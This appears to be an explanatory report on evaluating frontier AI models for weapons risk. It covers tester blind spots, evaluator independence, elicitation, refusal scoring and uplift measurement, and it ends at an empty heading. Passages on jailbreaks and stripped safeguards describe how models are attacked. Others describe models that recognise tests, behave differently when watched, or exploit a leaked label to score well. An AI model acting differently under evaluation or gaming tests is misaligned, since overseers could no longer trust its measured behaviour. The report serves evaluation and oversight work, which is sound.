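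On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine human control, not whether the models can help with weapons, and their access has agreed limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of the results should be able to see how much the evaluators were allowed to examine.

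## Choosing testers and allowing for their blind spots

Two teams with the same access to a model can report very different findings, because people mostly notice the problems they have learned to recognise. A virologist and a network security specialist might each test a model for a week and report almost entirely different problems. When a test finds no problems, readers therefore need to know who the testers were.

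### What different testers find and miss

Subject experts are best at judging how useful an answer is. A chemist can tell a fluent but useless reply from one that solves a real problem, and knows which problems stop people in practice. But chemists may not know how to get past a classifier. If the public version of a model refuses their questions, they may give up where someone with no chemistry but more practice at jailbreaks would have got an answer. Experts can also overlook help that matters to beginners, because they no longer remember which steps they once found hard.

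Security specialists have the opposite strengths. They examine the whole product, including its accounts, filters and tools, and are used to looking for ways around them. Most can't tell whether the chemistry they extract is right, so they may report a jailbreak that produced nonsense as a serious failure. Pairing the two kinds of tester helps with both problems. GAO did something similar in its covert test, where outside experts helped judge the plans.

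Members of the public bring languages, work experience and unusual ideas that no small team has. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 people each had 50 minutes to attack models from eight companies, which is enough time to try a trick but not to work through a long task. Organisers also can't responsibly give a crowd a model with no safeguards, so open competitions are much better suited to testing safeguards than capabilities. Crowds tend to favour attacks that succeed easily, as Feffer and colleagues noticed in Anthropic's early exercise, and a prize for the most successful attacks would make this worse.

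Automated attackers can repeat a scenario far more often than a person would, as Gray Swan's agent did with Beam, so they are good at finding rare failures. However, an automated attacker needs a rule that defines success. If a model outputs something dangerous that the rule doesn't cover, the program won't flag it, whereas a person might stop and ask about it.

Bengio and colleagues write that what a red team finds depends partly on its instructions and the number of testing rounds, as well as on the make-up of the team and the model's tools. People asked to find anything "harmful" will probably spend more time on insults and less on toxins than people given a threat model about toxins. Further rounds let testers follow up on earlier findings, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

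The size of each effect is much harder to estimate because published exercises usually differ in several of these ways at once. A fair comparison would require giving different teams the same model, instructions and time, which is expensive when specialists are scarce.

### Blind spots built into software

Testers also inherit blind spots from their tools. Of the 23 resources in CSET's survey, 18 could run tests on a model directly, and the other five helped testers in other ways, such as generating prompts. Most of the 18 run a fixed series of prompts through a fixed process. This makes it easy to run thousands of tests, but the script can't follow up a promising reply as a person would. It also can't include a new kind of attack until a developer adds it, and many of the tools have no active developer. Such a tool could produce a clean result that looks impressive but covers only old attacks.

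Some tools are more flexible. AISI's Inspect lets testers build their own evaluations, but they have to supply the test questions and write code. CSET points out that teams without technical skills may be limited to the threat model the tool's developers had in mind. A chemist who can't program, for example, may have to use a chemistry test designed by a programmer.

Over half of the 18 tools used another AI model to score the answers, and none explicitly supported human scoring. AI scorers are faster than people and assess meaning better than a program that searches for forbidden words, but they can invent things, make biased judgements and miss another AI's mistakes. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable their scores were. If a scorer mistakes a dangerous answer for a harmless one, the tool records that the safeguards held, and the team has no reason to look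 at that answer again. A team can check for this by having an expert grade a random sample of the answers the scorer marked harmless.

To do that, the team needs the full log of prompts and answers. Many tools also produce a summary figure such as the attack success rate, which is convenient for comparing models but can't be checked without the log.

CSET found its 23 resources through people who work in red-teaming, so the resources aren't a random sample, and companies' private tools may be better. Teams can also read and score answers outside the tools. The survey therefore shows only that the tools make human scoring inconvenient, not that it is rare. Still, a team with a week before release may well use whichever scoring method its software makes easy.

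### Why more testers may not help

Suppose a developer hires ten virologists who trained in similar laboratories, gives them the same threat model and has them test in English with the same software. If one misses a weakness that appears only in Hindi, the other nine probably will too. Because their misses are not independent, ten clean results from this group justify little more confidence than one, and adding a single tester who speaks Hindi might improve coverage more than adding the other nine virologists did.

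Testers from different professions can still share a blind spot. Two outside firms may both have taken their threat model from the developer, or may rely on the same AI scorer. Readers can't tell this from the firms' names, so a model report that cites several outside teams should state what each one brought that the others lacked.

One remedy is to have separate teams work without seeing each other's findings. This stops the first team's ideas from steering the second and gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose team A finds ten weaknesses, team B finds eight, and four appear on both lists. Team B found four of team A's ten, so it seems to catch about 40% of what is there. If its eight findings are 40% of the total, there are about 20 weaknesses. Together the teams have found 14, so both have missed about six.

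Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that team B is no more likely to find a weakness because team A found it. In practice, both teams find the easy weaknesses, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If the teams had seven weaknesses in common instead of four, the estimated total would be about 11, all of which they had already found, even if the true number were 50. The teams must also decide when two findings are the same weakness, which is difficult when one trick can be worded in many ways.

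When two teams work without seeing each other's findings, neither can build on what the other has discovered. A sensible compromise is to keep the teams apart at first, record what each has found, and then let them compare notes and continue together.

Another remedy is to plant known weaknesses and see how many the testers catch. A developer could prepare a copy of the model with a filter switched off for one subject, or with refusals removed in one language. The lapse that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would be a realistic one to plant. If a team finds 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, its catch rate is 60%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even a rough estimate helps in judging a clean result, which would mean very little from a team that found only two of the 20.

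The catch rate applies only to weaknesses that resemble the planted ones. The people who design these have blind spots too, and may plant the kinds of failure that everyone already looks for. Testers who know about the planted weaknesses may search for signs of tampering instead of behaving like attackers. The developer must also keep the altered copy of the model separate from the version it releases.

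### What the standards ask of evaluators

Testers can also have a reason not to look hard. If the developer pays them, might hire them or decides whether to invite them back, they may stop early or understate a serious problem. Most recent rules on choosing evaluators address this conflict of interest.

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that test AI models. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs it. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must have a published policy on conflicts of interest and disclose any that bear on the evaluation. The checklist covers, for instance, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer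 or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 covers evaluators who work inside AI companies, and is stricter in places. The Forum says companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. They should also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report. Companies may ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.

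Redaction can still remove a great deal. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is unrelated to weapons but shows how such terms work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that they are taking METR's judgement on trust, so its independence matters more.

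The European Commission's AI Office is working on a way to grade evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026 and reported on the workshop in October. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office wants to score evaluators on both qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject and how to test models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence, and the Office says its views may change.

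A score could tell readers more than a list of disclosures, provided the European Commission rates expertise and independence separately. Otherwise an expert team that depends on the developer could get the same total as an independent team that knows little about biology. The two requirements will sometimes conflict, because the people best qualified to test a model have often worked for the companies that build them. In its *Call for participants* for another workshop, in January 2027, the Commission raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and of rotating individual evaluators. It also asks how to give evaluators credit for confidential work, which matters in weapons testing because much of the best experience is secret.

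### Bak-Coleman's objections

In two essays in late 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that these standards create an appearance of independence. His first concern is money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money paid for the environmental inspectors. He doubts that passing the money through a nonprofit removes the investors' influence.

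Bak-Coleman's second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), looks for loopholes in AEF-1. The checklist question covers only people who currently work for the developer, so it misses someone who left last month or is waiting for a job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the checklist question was "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have been open about the talks even though the checklist didn't require it.

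AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of the four outside assessors chosen by OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He prefers the rule that two American heart associations use for medical guidelines, under which an expert with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

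The hope of future access may be the hardest problem to fix, because no disclosure form can remove it. An evaluator who gets no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test the next unreleased model, and may worry that a harsh report will lead the developer to refuse. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

His essays don't show that any of these ties changed a finding, and he says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it, not individuals' intentions. That is a reasonable standard, and it is similar to the one in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Readers can also consider which way a conflict would bias an evaluator. An evaluator who hopes for more work from a developer has little reason to exaggerate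 its failures, so a damaging report from that evaluator is fairly credible and a clean one needs more support. Donors who worry about AI catastrophes might push evaluators towards finding danger.

### Who should choose and pay

Evaluators reply that they limit their conflicts and disclose the rest. They have made quite different choices about money:

- **Transluce** accepts donations from AI company employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all without conditions. It had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, and it excludes staff from evaluating a developer in which they or their spouses have a significant financial interest.
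- **METR** also lives on donations, but METR refuses them from employees of leading AI companies. It does accept free access and model usage from the companies, as METR states on its website.
- **Apollo Research** generally charges developers a market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that its pay never depends on the outcome and that it refuses miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates.

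Each arrangement leaves the evaluator somewhat dependent. Transluce's figures are a good example of disclosure, but they also support Bak-Coleman's point, since people at two of the companies it might evaluate supplied 38% of its revenue. Refusing such donations, as METR does, removes that problem but leaves fewer donors to ask. Charging a fee pays for skilled staff but gives the evaluator a financial interest in winning the client's next contract. Developers also have their own criteria for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess and should understand how evaluations can go wrong, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

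A better reply to Bak-Coleman is to take that choice away from the developer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, by their estimate roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, assessors would rotate between companies, and a protected channel would let them report interference. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial audits in which similar incentives biased findings in management's favour.

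The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would have less incentive to please a client, because the client couldn't reward them with the next contract. But the companies that most needed an audit could stay out. The proposal also warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies, so auditors might become more exposed to politics.

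Neither plan would stop an auditor from taking a job at a company it had assessed, unless the rules included a cooling-off period. A developer could still hinder an assessor it didn't want by being slow to provide model versions or answer questions, so the fund or clearinghouse would need enforceable terms of access as well as control of the money.

Accreditation could also recreate shared blind spots. Koivula and Tlaie want a set of approved evaluation methods that can change as the technology does, which would help keep out incompetent testers. But if the list changes slowly, every accredited team may use the same methods and miss the same things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York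 City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but is apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An accreditor of teams that test AI models for weapons capabilities could reduce the risk of shared blind spots by reserving part of each assessment for methods the testers choose themselves.

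## Measuring the most a model can do

Even a skilled, independent team can get a low score from a model that has the ability the team is looking for. A model that scores 20% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting may lack the knowledge, which would be reassuring. But it may also have refused most of the questions, run out of computing time, lost marks to a faulty answer key, or behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Testers have to check the test records to find out which of these happened, because the score alone doesn't show it.

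| Possible cause of a low score | What the records show | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Complete attempts with genuine mistakes | The score stays low with better tools, more time and no refusals, and on harmless tasks of similar difficulty |
| The model refused | Refusals, blocked requests or deliberately vague answers | Count these answers separately, and repeat the test on a version that doesn't refuse |
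| The model had poor tools or too little computing time | Tool errors, unfinished attempts, or scores that keep rising with the budget | Repair the tools, raise the limit and see whether the score rises |
| The test has a design fault | Strong and weak models score alike, or experts dispute the answer key | Have experts take the test, and try another format |
| The model recognised the test | Remarks about a test, or nothing visible | Repeat the task in a more realistic setting and compare |

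The easiest first step is usually to read the transcripts of failed attempts. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its staff saw strong biological reasoning in the transcripts of one agent test, but also simple mistakes such as wrong indentation in a script. Those mistakes reflect the model's coding ability more than its grasp of biology, and a person working with the model could correct them in seconds.

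The fault can also lie in how testers run the model. The same model may perform worse with one hosting company than another, because some hosts limit how much text it can take in or store its weights less precisely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from a group of government testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking a small sample of results against the developer's published scores. Developers make mistakes too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and revised some of the health scores 19 days later because it had misconfigured the test.

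A faulty test can also make a model look better than it is. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to judge which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that each set contained exactly one right answer, but a label in the test software revealed this, and some earlier versions of Astra detected it. OpenAI has since retired the test. The final version of Astra scored 0% on it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, which alone would have been a good reason to inspect the test.

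### A virology test in two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test shows how much a test's format can obscure a model's ability. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists several statements about it. In the easier format, the model picks one correct statement. In the format SecureBio recommends, the model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

In OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3, which used the easier format, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this with SecureBio's later results in the harder format, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If both models answered all 322 questions, a gap this large would appear between equally good models only about 2% of the time. The easier format missed a real difference, and anyone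 relying on it would have thought that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

The likely reason is that a model can get the mark in the easier format by identifying one correct statement, even if it cannot judge the others. In the harder format it must judge them all correctly. Suppose each question has five statements. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly, each independently of the rest, would get all five right on 35% of questions (0.81⁵), while one that judges 85% correctly would do so on 44% (0.85⁵). A four-point difference in accuracy on single statements therefore becomes a nine-point difference in score. Guessing also helps much less in the harder format, since a random guess has one chance in 31 of being right instead of one in five.

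Besides the change in format, OpenAI had an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the later tests itself. SecureBio's advice came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. Reed and colleagues make the narrower criticism that the report didn't explain how the choice of format might affect the result. It did explain this for another test, which OpenAI had made harder by removing the multiple-choice answers.

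Comparing scores from different formats can hide progress. In the harder format, the score rose from 44% for o3 to about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio measured in late 2026. OpenAI's 59% for o3 came from an easier format, so comparing it with Astra's 61% would wrongly suggest almost no progress in a year and a half. Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score.

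The human baseline has the same problem. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The experts took the harder version, so their score should be compared with o3's 44%, not its 59%. Reed and colleagues mix the formats in a chart comparing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts. They say so in the caption, but a reader who looked only at the bars would overestimate the model's lead.

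### Refusals and corrected scores

Testers can count a refusal as wrong, leave it out or count it as right, and this choice can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people usually learn by doing the work. The threshold was 80%, based on the answers experts most often gave. Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right, which corresponds to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers.

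| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63% | Below |
| Leave out | 38 of 44 | 86% | Above |
| Count as right | 54 of 60 | 90% | Above |

To reach the threshold, Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 refused questions right. It got 86% of the others right, so it probably could have, unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI relies on the highest figure, which is sensible for a safety decision because any error makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But that figure is a poor guide to progress over time. OpenAI notes that some of Astra's scores jumped mainly because it refused more often than earlier models.

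SecureBio leaves refusals out when it scores a model and calls the result refusal-corrected. As with its GPT-6.2 Astra scores, this measures the model's ability on the questions it answered, not how much help a user would get. A refusal-corrected score can rise when a developer strengthens the safeguards, if the model starts refusing questions it would have got wrong.

The correction also becomes unreliable when a model refuses many questions. On SecureBio's test about especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score but refused over 90% of the test. The few questions it answered may have been the easiest ones, or the ones that looked least dangerous. SecureBio marks scores with high refusal rates with a warning sign on its charts, and any corrected score is best read alongside its refusal rate.

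Some refusals contain help. In SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, the model sometimes said it couldn't assist, then suggested a supposedly safer alternative that answered part of the original question. On one task, it made a refusal statement in every attempt but still earned marks. A score corrected for refusals would leave out all of those attempts, and the 100% refusal rate would make the safeguards look perfect. Evaluators have to read each refusal in full to find any help it contains.

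Testers also need to know whether a refusal came from the model or from the provider's filter. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes an exercise in which AI agents judged whether biology tasks should be accepted or refused. In one set-up using GPT-5.5, 60% of the routine tasks ended in a refusal. The provider's filter blocked 40% before the model could decide, and the model refused another 20%. Switching off the filter would let testers see how the model handled the blocked tasks, but the model could still refuse them.

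The best way to measure the most a model can do is to test a version that has neither filters nor trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a hazardous agent task that the safeguarded model refused outright. The version without safeguards got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task. The GPT-6.2 Astra configurations later showed a similar contrast.

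Removing refusals doesn't always raise a score. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, a version of GPT-6 Astra without refusals scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. On another biology test, the version without refusals scored higher, 0.45 to 0.42. These differences may be chance, or the extra training may have slightly changed the model's abilities. OpenAI ran both versions and used the higher result, which is good practice when trying to measure the most a model can do.

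### Tools, attempts and computing time

Models that reason at length before answering usually do better with more computing time. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised in biology, with GPT-5.5 Pro, which has roughly ten times the computing budget of ordinary GPT-5.5. Pro did better on virology, but the two models also had different training, and Rosalind's did not focus on virology, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the budget. The International Network cites AISI research on cyber tasks that found higher success rates with larger budgets. It says the gain depends on the subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics.

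Tools matter less on some tests than others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent. Running code helps little when a question depends on an obscure fact, but a missing tool can make an agent task impossible. Readers have no standard way to correct a score from a poorly equipped test.

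Allowing more attempts can greatly change a result. A model that completes a task in 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. An evaluator could accurately report 5% or 92% for the same model, depending on whether the score is the average success rate or the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may fail in the same way all fifty times.

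The best score from many attempts is more relevant than the average when an attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer soon finds out whether an attempt worked, so fifty low-effort attempts are a realistic threat. Someone with fifty laboratory plans would have to know which one to trust or take weeks to try them. In biology, the average is therefore often closer to the help a non-expert would get.

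Running the same test at several budgets helps testers judge whether they have found a model's limit, which they can't do from a single score. If a model scores 20%, 30% and 40% as they double the budget twice, they haven't found its limit and should report 40% as a minimum. Scores of 38%, 40% and 40% would be much better evidence of a limit, although a new tool could still raise the score.

The setting also depends on the purpose of the test. In August 2026 OpenAI said it ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper limit. It ran its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting used in the product, because this covers the vast majority of use. That is a reasonable way to estimate what most people experience, but an attacker can choose a higher setting, so tests of safeguards against serious misuse should cover the higher settings too.

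### When elicitation is sufficient

Testers could always try another prompt or build a better tool, so they need a way to decide when to stop. In February 2026 the International Network's members agreed that evaluators should test either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the objective. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members hadn't settled which elicitation work to prioritise when money and time are short.

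The Network finished its guidance on automated tests in July. Under this guidance, evaluators should draw out a model's abilities to the level that the objective requires, record every change they make and explain why they chose the final settings. This makes it possible to judge their effort, but the guidance doesn't set a number of hours, prompts or attempts, so evaluators decide when to stop.

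In an older proposal, when testers can stop depends on how sophisticated the expected attackers are. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Limited elicitation may be enough if the developer is worried about unsophisticated attackers, but for sophisticated ones testers need to search thoroughly for the best prompts and additions to the model. The template also suggests setting the danger threshold low enough that a model that does somewhat better in the real world than in testing wouldn't yet be dangerous.

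By this reasoning, a test that deliberately uses weak elicitation can still be useful. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to see whether it would come up with new biological threats. OpenAI told them to keep their requests short and open-ended, like those of a novice looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is encouraging about novices, but it doesn't establish what the experts could have got from the model with their full knowledge.

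Testers should also think about the decision their result will inform. France's evaluation institute recommends first asking which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For example, OpenAI decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as "High" risk because it exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests of practical biology. On the fourth, it scored 45% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54%. More work might have closed that gap, but it wouldn't have changed the classification.

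Scores below every threshold convincingly rule out a danger only if further effort has stopped producing gains and the remaining gap to each threshold is larger than any gain the testers could reasonably expect. Astra scored below the thresholds for the more serious "Critical" level on all four of OpenAI's current biology tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound, and that more training, longer runs or different software could bring out more capability.

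Testers can also overfit their elicitation by adjusting a prompt until it suits one particular set of questions. If they try a hundred prompts and report the best score, part of that score will be luck. The Network therefore recommends three separate groups of questions: two to five questions for first experiments, about 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the last 20–30% for the final score. Testers shouldn't look at the last group until they have finished tuning.

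This is harder with small tests. A test of 60 questions would leave only 12 to 18 for the final score, so each question would be worth at least five percentage points. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. For a small test on a dangerous subject, it may be better to use all the questions and accept some overfitting, as long as the testers disclose it in their report, because a score that is slightly too high is usually less dangerous than one that is too low.

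The guidance doesn't cover agent tasks or safeguard tests, although the results of both can depend heavily on the testers' effort. AISI says that the Network's next work will pay particular attention to agents. For now, readers have to rely on each evaluator's own account, which has often lacked detail. Reed and colleagues examined three model reports from 2025 that were among the most detailed available at the time, and found no full description of elicitation in any of them.

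### Models that anyone can download

Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer therefore needs to find out before release what an altered version could do.

In 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the most its open-weight gpt-oss models could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers, acting as an attacker would, altered the models so that they no longer refused requests and were as capable as the researchers could make them in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous abilities.

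The altered models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. They may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but the increase was not substantial. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original models.

This is much stronger evidence than a high refusal rate. OpenAI had skilled staff, plenty of computing power and thorough knowledge of its own models, so most attackers at the time would have struggled to do better. The researchers could still measure only the capabilities they managed to bring out. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in releasing the models, which is a reason to have outsiders check or repeat this kind of work.

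If OpenAI's own standard of danger is sound, the comparison with o3 deserves more weight than the comparison with other open-weight models, which has the same weakness as Reflection's relative threshold for Beam.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often show signs of recognising a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that looked for these signs in a model's internal calculations rather than its written output. The research found them in about 26% of problems from a widely used programming benchmark and in 16% of a test involving destructive coding. They appeared in under 1% of real conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had agreed to share. The signs show that the model was treating many tests differently from ordinary use, but they don't prove that it changed its behaviour.

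Models find some tests much easier to recognise than others. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI asked models to sort records into tests and real use. The models did little better than chance at distinguishing tests made of ordinary coding tasks from AISI staff's real use of a coding agent. But two Claude models could recognise tests that gave an AI research assistant an opportunity to sabotage safety research. This is worrying for tests of dual-use capabilities, which also tend to contain unusual and obviously dangerous requests. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks.

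A test that finds no danger is harder to interpret if the model appears to recognise that it is being tested. A model that refuses every dangerous request in such a test might still comply if the same request seemed to come from an ordinary user. A low capability score may likewise not reflect how the model would perform in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes measuring how much behaviour changes between a task that looks like a test and the same task made to look like real use, and limiting safety claims accordingly. For example, if a model refused 98% of requests in an obvious test and 90% in a realistic one, the developer shouldn't use the 98% figure to describe the public product.

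Testers can start by comparing results from attempts in which the model mentions being tested with results from those in which it doesn't. If the results are similar, recognition of the test is less likely to explain them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the requests that look most like tests may also be the most dangerous, and a change in behaviour would matter most on those. The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that there is no established way to measure this yet.

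A more realistic test is a better check, but realistic tests of weapons and cyberattack capabilities are difficult because they could be dangerous. Outside testers with deeper access could also examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it recognizes the test, as the research on Claude did. A model report with a clean result should state whether anyone looked for these signs, how often they appeared, and whether the result was the same without them.

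## Judging whether the output would help an attacker

A page of fluent instructions or a score above the expert average may look alarming, but neither shows that a model makes harm more likely, even when testers have drawn out the best performance they can. The instructions could be wrong, which expert graders can check. They could be right but no more helpful than what a search engine would have found, and testers need an experiment with people to find that out. Or they could be more helpful, but only at a step that never stopped anyone. To decide whether the step matters, testers have to consider everything else an attacker would need.

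### Grading the answers

Graders need written criteria, because two experts can both call an answer "dangerous" and mean different things. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked technical experts to rate separately how accurate each part of a plan was, how complete it was and how likely it was to work. A textbook passage might score well on accuracy but badly on completeness, and a single score for danger would hide that difference.

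At least four experts graded each plan. Two had technical backgrounds, and two knew about terrorism, intelligence, policing or the military. If their scores differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale, another expert also graded the plan. Graders didn't know whether a plan's writer had used a model. This is important because someone who expects models to be dangerous may rate a plan as more dangerous if they know its writer used one.

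When most answers are harmless, the percentage on which judges agree can overstate how reliably they identify dangerous ones. Suppose two experts read the same 100 answers, each marks ten as dangerous, and they agree on 90. Two people who picked their ten at random would agree on about 82, because both would mark most answers harmless. Of the 15 answers that at least one expert called dangerous, the experts agreed on only five. A report that gives only the 90% figure omits this disagreement, which readers most need to know about. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance, would be 0.44 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

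The rate at which an AI judge agrees with experts is misleading when few answers are dangerous. If experts find 20 dangerous answers among 1,000, an AI judge that calls everything harmless will agree with them 98% of the time. Testers should report what share of the dangerous answers the AI judge caught and how many harmless ones it flagged. Gupta and colleagues suggest having an AI score the answers first and experts check the scores, but they warn that testers would have to compare the results carefully with purely human grading. Seeing the AI's score first may bias an expert's judgment towards it.

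Cruder automatic scoring can be nearly useless. For one measure, Gupta and colleagues counted a conversation as technical instruction if a single reply contained a word from each of two lists, one with words like "steps" and the other with words like "gram". Most cake recipes would meet this test, and at least 96% of the conversations in every domain did.

### Calculating uplift

Even a correct and complete answer may add nothing to what a person could already do. Researchers usually calculate this added ability, called uplift, by subtracting performance with ordinary tools from performance with the model.

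Suppose 80 beginners try to repair a broken radio. Half have a search engine, and half have a search engine and a chatbot. Four of the 40 people in the search group succeed (10%), compared with eight in the chatbot group (20%). The uplift is ten percentage points, but chance could easily have produced a gap that size. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about five points worse with the chatbot to 25 points better. With 800 people and the same percentages, it would run from about five to 15 points better.

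Suppose the chatbot doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. A trial with 40 people in each group would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Otherwise, the researchers would accurately report "no significant difference" even though the effect is real. They would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This probability of detecting a real effect is called statistical power, and it was very low in most early uplift studies.

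Instead of subtracting, Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing performance with the model by performance without it, which would give 2 for the radio. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, though, an infinite ratio could come from a single success with the model and none without it. The ratio also makes less sense for ratings than for success rates, because it changes if the scale starts at 0 instead of 1. Readers can calculate either measure from the raw numbers for both groups, so those are worth looking for.

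### RAND's 2024 study

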